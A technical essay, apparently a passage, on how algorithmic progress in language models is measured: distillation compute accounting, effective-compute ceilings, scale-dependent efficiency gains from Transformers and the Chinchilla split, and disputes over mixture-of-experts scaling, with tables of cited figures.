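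Scher also gives a reason why better methods might matter more at the frontier. If returns to compute fall steeply there, progress by scaling alone would need enormous budgets, and a better method would replace a great deal of compute. Suppose a new method cuts the excess loss by 10%. Under the power law, the old method would have to multiply its budget by

$$0.9^{-1/\alpha}$$

to match it. That is about 2.9 when α is 0.10 and 8.2 when α is 0.05. If the old method's curve flattens as runs grow, the same improvement is therefore worth more compute in larger runs. The argument fits pretraining loss best, since returns clearly diminish there. Scher is unsure how strongly they diminish on the tasks people care about.

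### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts a missing word, and the training procedure raises the probability the model gave to the correct one. In distillation, a trained model, the teacher, reads the same text and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts a second, usually smaller model, the student, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

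*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in blanks. To complete "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and low ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world". A student model trained to match these probabilities learns from one sentence which words are plausible there, whereas ordinary text supplies only one word.

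Developers now also use the term loosely for training a student on text that the teacher wrote, a form of synthetic data (training data that a model generates). This method doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a company can use it with a rival's model.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A researcher comparing the two training runs would record an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. The 97% figure compares average scores on nine language tasks, 77.0 for DistilBERT and 79.5 for BERT. The gap was wider on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where DistilBERT scored 59.9 and BERT 69.3.

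The 3% is less certain, because Sanh and colleagues give no training compute for BERT. They compare DistilBERT's 90 hours on eight GPUs with RoBERTa's day on 1,024 GPUs, which also comes to about 3%. RoBERTa is a later version of BERT, so the saving over the original may be different.

DistilBERT also reused part of BERT's training, because Sanh's team built it by copying every second layer of BERT before training it further. When they started from random parameters instead, the average score fell by 3.7 points, more than the gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

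### Counting the teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, divide the cost of distillation into three parts in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). A common approximation is that a model with *N* parameters uses 2*N* operations to process a token and three times as many to train on it. The total cost is then

$$C = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,$$

where *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ are the sizes of the student and the teacher, and *D*ₛ and *D*ₜ are the numbers of tokens on which they train. The table applies this to an invented case in which a teacher with 400 billion parameters and a student with 40 billion each train on 10 trillion tokens.

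| Use of compute | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Running the teacher on the student's training text | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

Researchers usually count only the first row as the student's training compute. If the student nearly matched the teacher's performance, they would record a gain of nearly tenfold. But the developer would have used about 40% more compute than it took to train the teacher alone.

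Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, a separate, stronger model, GPT-4o, generated that data, using about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, in line with draft guidelines from the European Commission.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training when the compute budget includes training the teacher. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law to the results. Under this law, a model trained in the ordinary way always reaches a lower loss than a distilled model of the same size if the budget includes the teacher's training. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already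 exists or has other uses. Even when the teacher's training isn't counted, ordinary training catches up once the student's budget is large enough, though larger students benefit from distillation up to larger budgets.

Distillation can shift the measured curve without raising its top. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation may let a developer match that model with a small fraction of the compute, which moves the curve left at that level of capability. But Epoch AI notes that the developer can't then use the full 10²⁵ FLOP to train a student and expect a better model, because there is no stronger teacher. Amodei's argument that companies reinvest their savings in smarter models therefore doesn't hold for distillation, which only reduces the compute needed to approach the best existing teacher, whereas his compute multipliers apply at every budget.

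The versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek distilled from R1 follow this pattern. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI gives the distilled models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA's science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
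| Student, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student scored below the teacher on every test, by a margin that depended heavily on the test. The measured efficiency gain would be far larger on MATH than on GPQA. However, in some of Busbridge's runs the student reached a lower loss than its teacher, so the teacher is not an absolute limit.

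### What the headline rates measure

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three similar estimates of yearly progress describe different things. Byrnes attributes the eight-month halving of compute needs that Epoch AI estimates mostly to the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs. The threefold yearly rate from Gundlach and colleagues concerns inference, or running a finished model, so it measures how fast the compute needed for answers of a given quality falls.

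Byrnes thinks Amodei's fourfold annual rate partly counts the same progress twice. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000-fold, and he reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000-fold. He credits changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer with probably less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. As an example of double counting, he imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, that share falls to 40% because larger clusters are harder to coordinate, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might call that a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would overstate the total.

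Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Byrnes's tenfold figure is a guess. He first guessed three- to fivefold, then raised it after readers listed methods he had missed. His observation that the three rates measure different things does not depend on the guess.

He thinks that distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, until a small model reaches a level of quality that once required a large one. A reader objected that distillation should give small models a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it, and that small models should then improve only as fast as large ones.

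Byrnes replied with an example. Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils the later Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models might score the same, because Bob's better teacher model makes up for his smaller student. That score would then cost less to reach, even though the distillation method has not changed.

The reply works as long as teachers keep improving. On this account, cheaper inference is mostly a result of progress at the frontier, so using it to forecast that progress would be circular. If the largest models stopped improving, this source of savings would run out as students approached their teachers. It may run out sooner, because when Busbridge and colleagues improved the teacher and kept the student the same, the student eventually got worse. They measured pretraining loss in fairly small models, so we can't tell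 whether the same would happen to students that train on a reasoning model's written answers.

Catch-up can also happen without a teacher model. Byrnes cites nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop in cost might combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, a fivefold gain from better learning algorithms and a 2.5-fold gain from better use of the chips, with better data supplying the rest. All of these could help larger models too, but the $73 figure does not show by how much.

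### Fast progress without distilled models

If distillation were behind most of the measured gains, leaving out distilled models should make progress look much slower. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks, then modelled capability as

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b,$$

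where *b* stands for the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shared one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the two and taking the exponential gives a sixfold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability. The results were similar when they included distilled models.

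For the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable, Ho and colleagues found a faster rate of about ninefold. Scher's distinction suggests a difference in this direction, but the ranges overlap almost entirely, at 1 to 50 for the most capable models and 3 to 40 for the most efficient. The value of *k* is based on only twelve models, and some distilled models may remain in the data because companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

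Even so, the result counts against the strong form of the catch-up view. By their estimate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, while the frontier rose by about 0.55, so roughly half of the progress at the frontier would come from better methods. That calculation assumes that *k* is the same for every method and scale, which proponents of the steeper-curve view dispute.

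Distillation may also help the leaders. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, and Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. If a company's model is too slow or expensive to offer widely, the students distilled from it can be the best models available to customers, and distillation then raises the frontier of released models. These students still depend on the large training run, which their own training compute doesn't include. The company can also use the large model to train several students, which is one of the conditions under which Busbridge's team found distillation worthwhile.

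Followers have less control over the models they distill from, because a leading company can keep its best model private or restrict who uses it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, while distilling R1 can take only about 4 billion. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can make followers several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Leaders also benefit, because they copy methods that followers publish. A follower would need new methods of its own to overtake the leaders, though catching up first would make that easier.

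## The view that new methods reach levels compute alone could not

If an old method levels off as training runs grow, the compute saved at scores it can reach says little about what a new method adds beyond them. A made-up example shows how much is missed. Suppose that with *C* units of training compute, the old and new methods score

$$S_{\text{old}} = 80 - \frac{40}{\sqrt{C}}, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = 90 - \frac{40}{\sqrt{C}}$$

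on a test marked out of 100. Both scores rise ever more slowly and approach ceilings of 80 and 90. At every budget the new method scores exactly ten points more. The fixed-performance gain at a score *S* works out as

$$\left(\frac{90 - S}{80 - S}\right)^2.$$

| Score | Old method needs | New method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.25x |
| 70 | 16 | 4 | 4x |
| 78 | 400 | 11.1 | 36x |
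| 79 | 1,600 | 13.2 | 121x |
| 80 | no amount suffices | 16 | undefined |
| 85 | no amount suffices | 64 | undefined |

On the same two curves, the new method is about twice as efficient as the old one at a score of 60 and 121 times as efficient at 79. From 80 upwards, effective compute is undefined because the old method cannot reach those scores with any amount of compute. The new method reaches 80 with 16 units of compute, the same amount that gave the old method a score of 70.

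Suppose a forecaster measures the 4x gain at a score of 70 and treats it as extra compute. For a run of 16 units, the forecaster reads the old method's curve at 64 units and predicts a score of 75, but the new method scores 80. For a run of 400 units, the forecaster predicts 79, but the new method scores 88. No multiplier can raise the forecast above 80, because the forecaster is still using the old method's curve, which never goes above 80.

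For image classifiers, too, how much better algorithms seem to matter depends on the performance threshold chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an easy threshold makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models soon reach it with more compute. With a hard threshold, algorithms account for almost all of the improvement.

### Progress before anyone reaches a level

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain starting from AlexNet, whose accuracy no earlier system had matched. AlexNet was therefore a large reduction in the compute needed to reach that accuracy, and they left out this reduction only because it is harder to estimate.

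Hernandez and Brown use games to suggest how large the efficiency gains before a capability first appears might be. DQN was a 2013 program that learned to play simple video games, and AlphaGo was the first program to beat top professionals at Go, with the help of a search through possible moves. Hernandez and Brown think that scaling up DQN to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute. They also consider the extreme case, where the only earlier method is brute-force search, which needs explosively more compute as problems grow. Measured from there, they argue, the progress that first made a capability possible is astronomically larger than any later saving. They infer that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than after, and that the 44x figure may strongly underestimate progress on image classification over the period.

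The limit argument is right about the total gain from new methods, but it is little guide to the pace in any given decade, because it measures from brute force. The 1,000x figure for Go is a guess, and it is finite. If training budgets keep growing about fourfold a year, a factor of 1,000 equals about five years of growth. A method with that advantage would reach a given level of performance about five years before the old method, whereas a true ceiling would mean the old method never reached it.

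Researchers can compare models trained with the same compute, such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, without estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. Ho and colleagues do this for models that were at the frontier when they came out, as a check on their main estimates. The comparison works even when the new method reaches a capability that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute. However, it requires a scale on which the extra capability is meaningful, and it covers only amounts of compute that developers have already used.

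### An exchange about new paradigms

The same difficulty came up in a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The paper simulates progress after AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of compute stays constant. It models every improvement as growth in effective compute and assumes that each doubling improves capabilities as much as it has in recent years. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress in a single year would take a gain of 10³⁰. Davidson and Houlden think a more likely route is a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute".

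This confused one reader because, by the usual definition, any rise in capability is a rise in effective compute. The reader suggested the paper might mean that the rise in effective compute could be infinite, because no amount of compute would let the old paradigm catch up.

Davidson replied that the growth depends on which paradigm it is measured against. Such a shift could bring more than ten years of progress and more than a 10¹⁰-fold rise in effective compute relative to the old paradigm, even if efficiency relative to the new one might barely have changed. He imagined a paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A 100-fold efficiency gain within that paradigm is between six and seven doublings, each equivalent to a factor of 1,000 in the old paradigm, so the total gain measured against the old paradigm is roughly 10²⁰-fold.

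Both of those figures are finite. Davidson's example is a much steeper curve that the old paradigm could match in principle, whereas the reader suggested a ceiling that no amount of compute could lift. In practice, a developer who needs 10²⁰ times more compute is as stuck as one for whom no amount is enough. Effective compute is still defined in the first case but not in the second, and it doesn't help anyone plan a training run in either.

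Davidson imagines a paradigm whose curve is about ten times as steep as today's, which would also be far outside recent experience. By the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's curve is only about 1.35 times as steep as the LSTM's. That doesn't make such a paradigm impossible, and Davidson and Houlden list leaving it out as a limitation of their model. Their model also leaves out the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress, and they expect it to underestimate the extremes in both directions.

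Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before it reaches its limits. They explain in a footnote that they mean upward gains, or more capability from the same training compute, and that the room for downward gains, or less compute for the same capability, could be much smaller. A 10¹⁶-fold saving on their assumed starting point, a system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, would leave 10¹² FLOP. One H100 chip at peak speed could do that much work in less than a thousandth of a second, and nobody expects to train an expert researcher with so little. If they are right, measured savings could run out while better methods continued to raise the frontier.

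### Tenfold from algorithms, tenfold from chips

Effective compute also assumes that a tenfold gain buys the same thing whether it comes from better algorithms or from more chips. Ryan Greenblatt doubts this. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* he asks what a developer would gain from better software once AI systems can do all of a company's AI research. His guess is that each tenfold rise in effective compute would let the developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled. (The standard deviation here is the spread of ability among the people in a profession. One standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile.)

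In a later comment Greenblatt stressed that he meant gains from algorithms, and that a literal tenfold increase in chips would work somewhat differently. Many algorithmic advances make a model faster or cheaper to run but offer no way to make it more capable, so it is easier to improve skill, speed and cost together than to push one of them much further. If researchers focused entirely on skill and threw away the savings they could not convert into skill, he would expect perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations for each tenfold gain. On these guesses, giving up three times as many copies and a quarter more speed adds only 0.1 to 0.2 of a standard deviation. Extra chips are more flexible because a developer can put all of them into a larger training run.

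This counts against the ceiling view as much as it supports it. Algorithms may reach capability levels that compute alone cannot, but some of what counts as algorithmic progress never raises the frontier. Greenblatt's figures can't be used to determine how much progress is of each kind. He compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which did about one standard deviation better on exams such as the LSAT and GRE with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, a figure that combines the contributions of chips and methods. He also says the post is more speculative and confusing than most of his.

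Greenblatt's best illustration of a level that quantity cannot reach comes from Go. He thinks the strongest Go program developers could build with 10²⁵ FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that possibly "no number of earths would suffice" to produce its equal, because the human brain has physical limits. If so, the program could not be rated by how many people one would have to search to find its match, just as a score above 80 cannot be expressed as an amount of effective compute. Nobody has run this experiment, though the gap between top programs and top players makes the claim plausible.

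Others object to effective compute because it puts unlike improvements on one scale. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Nesov imagines a farm whose apple, orange and pear harvests each grow tenfold, one crop per year. If the three crops started out equal, the total harvest has grown tenfold, not the 1,000-fold that multiplying the gains would give. He argues that cheaper chips help with everything and their gains compound, while most algorithmic gains apply to whatever mattered when researchers found them and stop being useful a few years later. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, relies on effective compute but acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic advances to a single dimension. It also ignores the difference between parallel and sequential work. A new method that removes a sequential bottleneck could do something that ten times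 more chips would not.

### Ceiling or slow growth

The ceiling argument depends on old methods really levelling off, which is hard to establish. Suppose a researcher runs the old method from the table with 100, 200 and 400 units of compute and gets scores of 76, 77.2 and 78. These scores fit a curve with a ceiling at 80, but they fit a curve that gains one point with every doubling (76, 77 and 78) almost as well. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score in this range by about 1.3 points, so the researcher can't tell from these results which curve is right.

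The curves then diverge. If the old method gains a point per doubling of compute, it reaches 80 with 1,600 units and 85 with 51,200. The new method's gain is then 100x at 80 and 800x at 85, where the table lists it as "undefined". Finding out which curve is right would require compute budgets that developers have no reason to use on an old method.

Fitted formulas can also hide a ceiling. The scale that Ho and colleagues use assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of compute without limit, so it assigns a finite multiplier to any improvement, even one over a method that had stalled. Gundlach's team credits the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers with a 352-fold gain by 2023, which also assumes that the LSTM's curve, fitted to small runs, continues to far larger ones. If LSTMs would have levelled off before that scale, 352 is too low. Nobody has trained an LSTM that large, so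 the best-documented change of method is evidence that Transformers have a steeper curve, but it doesn't show whether LSTMs have a ceiling.

A second difficulty is that a developer may need a lot of compute to benefit from the new method, even if its ceiling really is higher. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with ordinary algorithms. An algorithm that takes 100*N* steps on a problem of size *N* is slower than one that takes *N*² steps until *N* passes 100. People without the compute for larger problems will sensibly use the second, although it scales worse. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Transformers may have improved image classifiers in this way, by doing well in large runs even if they need more compute than older designs to reach the same performance.

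In that case the measured saving has the wrong sign. Another invented method scores 95 − 100/√*C* on the test above. It needs 8.2 units to score 60, against 4 for the old method, so a researcher would report that it halves efficiency. The two methods score the same at 16 units. At a score of 78 the new method is more than 11 times as efficient, and it can reach scores that the old one never can.

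A method can exceed the old limit on capability and still leave progress dependent on larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this in a simple model. Capability grows in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, *A*, as long as training compute, *T*, is larger than *A*. Once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms add nothing and capability stays at *T*². A large improvement in algorithms, even one made by AI systems doing their own research, would then raise capability only up to the limit set by existing chips. Doubling training compute would quadruple that limit.

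## Whether efficiency gains grow or shrink with scale

A new method's advantage grows with scale if its loss falls faster than the old method's as training runs get larger, and shrinks if its loss falls more slowly. Researchers can measure how fast each method's loss falls in smaller runs and use the results to forecast the gain at larger compute budgets, but the forecast holds only if the trends continue.

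### From slopes to gains

Suppose the old method spends *C* FLOP and ends with a loss of *aC*^(−α) above the floor, while the new method spends *B* FLOP and ends with *bB*^(−β). They reach the same loss when

$$a\,C^{-\alpha} = b\,B^{-\beta}.$$

The gain is *C*/*B*, the old method's compute divided by the new method's. Solving the equation for *B* or for *C* gives two expressions for it:

$$\frac{C}{B} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} B^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}.$$

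If the two exponents are equal, both powers are zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit, at a rate that depends on which method's compute the forecaster tracks. For example, if α/β = 0.7 and the old method's compute rises tenfold, the new method needs only about 5 times (10^0.7) as much compute as before to keep up, so the gain doubles. If the new method's compute rises tenfold instead, the old method needs about 27 times (10^(1/0.7)) as much as before, so the gain rises 2.7-fold.

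The second figure is the relevant one at the frontier, because a developer there chooses a budget for the best method available and nobody trains the old method at a matching scale. The difference between the two rates grows quickly with scale: over six tenfold increases in compute, the first gives a factor of about 63 and the second about 370.

### LSTMs against Transformers

The best-known measurement of these slopes comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared three kinds of language model. The first was a small Transformer with recent standard components. The second was the same model with four components, including the way it encodes the positions of words, reverted to roughly their 2017 form. The third was a single-layer LSTM built to a strong 2017 recipe.

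The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. The team trained all of them on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each kind of model, they tried eight learning rates (the size of the adjustments that training makes) at each of eleven sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the best rate. They then subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

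| Method | Fitted exponent | Growth in gain over the LSTM when the budget rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | – |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | 2.1x |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 2.4x |

The last column comes from the formula above. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By the fitted curves, moving from the first loss to the second takes about 100 times more compute for the LSTM and about 27 times more for the Transformer. The team extrapolates to a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. An earlier version of the paper, which Tillman quotes in the notes for Forethought, gave about 6, 28 and 91 instead of 7.9, 29 and 77.

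Modernising the Transformer barely changed its slope. The modern version reached the same loss as the 2017-style one with 1.33 times less compute. Taken at face value, the small difference in slope would raise that gain by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, which Gundlach's team treats as negligible. The team also compared Adam and SGD, two procedures for adjusting a Transformer's parameters, and found little difference in slope.

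When the team tested the newer components one at a time, the product of the separate gains was 3.55-fold, far above the 1.33-fold gain they measured with the components together. The team suggests that an old component may perform worse in a modern design than in its original one. Multiplying separately measured improvements therefore tends to overstate progress.

The correction to Kaplan's recipe for splitting a budget between model size and data is a different kind of scale-dependent gain. Gundlach's team trained no models for it. They took DeepMind's Chinchilla formula for loss as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's split instead. Their formula gives these values:

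| Budget under Kaplan's recipe (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x |
| 10²¹ | 1.9x |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |
| 10²⁵ | 46x |

The gain starts near 1 and, in the largest runs, roughly triples with every tenfold increase in budget, which is faster than the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew. The last two rows are hypothetical, since developers knew about the correction before most runs reached that size. Even the 3.7x overstates the historical gain if developers did not follow Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

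### What the 3,360-fold figure rests on

Gundlach's team gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold for 2023, at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers that use Kaplan's split, a 3.7-fold gain from the better split, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything that does not depend on scale. The team attributes 88% of the total to scale-dependent changes because the first two factors multiply to about 1,309, and the logarithm of 1,309 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360. The remaining 12% is still a 2.6-fold gain in efficiency.

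The paper's headline figure of 1,309 is how many times as much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a Transformer of 2023. If 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's budget, the paper's fitted curves put the 2017-style Transformer about 1,400-fold ahead of the LSTM, close to the reported figure. If it is the LSTM's budget, they give only about 230-fold.

That LSTM would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the fitted curve, the LSTMs in the experiments needed a little under 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the lower of the two measured losses. The estimate assumes that a straight line fitted to small LSTMs continues for another seven orders of magnitude. The fits are very tight within the measured range, but that cannot show whether the trend holds so far beyond it.

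Small errors in the slopes have large effects over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach's team widened and narrowed the gap between the exponents by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the gap without fixing the loss anywhere in the measured range, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so that finding is much more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate.

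The LSTM's slope is also the estimate most likely to be off because of poor tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When the team turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, one small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the LSTM's true curve is steeper than the fitted one, and the Transformer's gain grows more slowly with scale than the fits suggest. The team acknowledges this limitation and notes that researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap.

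Comparing exponents from different studies cannot make up for missing tuning. Other teams' estimates for ordinary Transformers range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending partly on the text and how it is tokenized. That range is more than twice as wide as the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the modern Transformer, so comparing the two is meaningful only when both models train on the same data.

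Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same years, 6.5 times the gain that Gundlach's team can account for. Better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and better training data may explain part of the difference. Published estimates are about 1.7-fold for tokenizers and up to threefold for data, but the team left both out of its total because the estimates are so uncertain. Together they would close most of the gap if their gains multiplied. Whitfill also argues that the 22,000-fold estimate is too high, so the real gap may be smaller.

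### Gains that appear in small runs

If scale-dependent changes dominate, a developer with little compute should gain much less from better methods. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), who are Josephson's team, tested this on small GPT-2-type models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The 3.5-fold gain that Josephson's essay gives for compute-independent changes comes from this work. The team also tested compute-dependent changes, which they define as those that help little or do harm at a baseline amount of compute but help a lot with more.

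Their paper covers two sizes of model. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse than the baseline, while the larger models matched it. This is consistent with gains that grow with scale, but the experiments don't show a net gain. The argument that such methods outperform the baseline in much larger runs relies on published results.

Those results for the Transformer are comparisons on translation. For English to German, the best earlier system needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the basic Transformer beat it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23-fold. For English to French, a larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ to match a system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 52-fold. The gain was about 2.2 times larger when the Transformer used seven times the compute, close to the 2.1 that Gundlach's exponents predict. The agreement may well be luck, because there are only two points,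 they come from different language pairs, and both earlier systems were ensembles, which use a lot of compute because they combine the answers of several models.

The two teams agree less about the small improvements. Sanderson and colleagues find gains of up to 3.5-fold, while Gundlach's older and newer Transformers differ by only 1.33-fold. The sets of changes only partly overlap. One of Sanderson's three is FlashAttention, which saves time by using a chip's memory better. As Gundlach's team points out, it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it is doubtful whether it belongs in a gain counted in FLOP. On either figure, changes that work at any scale are useful, but their gains are far smaller than the thousands-fold totals in the literature.

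### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sections, called experts, so it can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Nearly everyone agrees that this saves compute. The dispute is over whether it changes the constants *a* and *b* in the derivation, which would give a fixed gain, or the exponents, which would give one that grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constants rather than the exponents.

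Gundlach's team assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, based on earlier comparisons, most of which found a gain of about two or less. The team didn't train these models itself because they are hard to build and measure at small scale, and it says the gains from newer ways of increasing the number of experts might depend on scale.

An influential 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as they grow and that ordinary dense models would eventually overtake them. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attribute this result to Clark's team training every model on the same 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. This left the large models badly undertrained, which hurts mixture-of-experts models more because they need longer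 training before they do well. When each model gets the amount of data that suits its size, the advantage grows.

Krajewski's team also changed the size of the experts. Each expert in earlier models was as large as the part of the network it replaced. The team split each one into smaller experts and sent every token to correspondingly more of them, which allows a finer choice among them and leaves the amount of computation almost unchanged. They trained more than 100 models with between 129 million and 3.7 billion total parameters. In their fitted law, loss falls faster with more data in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones (the exponents are 0.147 and 0.127). They predict that a mixture-of-experts run of 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense run with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor passes 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

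Judging by the sizes they report, their largest runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the figure of 40 is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The fitted loss floor is also low, at 0.47, whereas Gundlach's team lists other estimates between about 1.7 and 2.0. As a result, the law predicts a loss of about 1.5 at 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is lower than other researchers think any model could reach on similar text. Floors vary with the text and the tokenizer, but a law that predicts losses below most of them is a weak guide to runs of that size.

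*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more careful set of runs from the Chinese company Ant Group. The team first found the best learning rate for each compute budget, then trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, at budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At every budget, loss fell as the share of active experts shrank, down to 0.8%, the lowest share they tried. For a fixed share, the gain over dense models grew with compute. Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active at a time.

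They then tested the prediction with one large run. A model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion trained on the same trillion tokens, so the first used about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the first averaged slightly higher on a broad set of tests, 45.5 against 44.0. This is good evidence for a gain of about seven at that scale. It is weaker evidence on whether the gain grows with scale, since there was no matching pair at 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models also trained on several times more text than the team's own fits recommend for their compute budgets. Companies train in a similar way, but the formula describes a different comparison.

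The table extends the three estimates to the same budgets.

| Estimate | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP | Growth when the budget rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.4 | 7 | 11 | about 26% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 26 | 35 | about 15% |

Only the constant 2, the 7 at 10²² and the 20 at 10²⁰ come directly from the papers. The other entries follow from Tian's fitted coefficients, taking the logarithms as base ten, and from the rise between 20 and 40 that Krajewski describes.

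Tian's team attributes its lower estimate to several differences between the studies. Krajewski's team used the same training settings at every budget, chose a sparser design with one expert active in 64 rather than one in 32, and defined expert size differently. Tian's figure is better supported because the team retuned the settings at each budget and checked its result with a large run. Gundlach's figure of 2 may still be roughly right for designs used up to 2023, since small experts became common only later.

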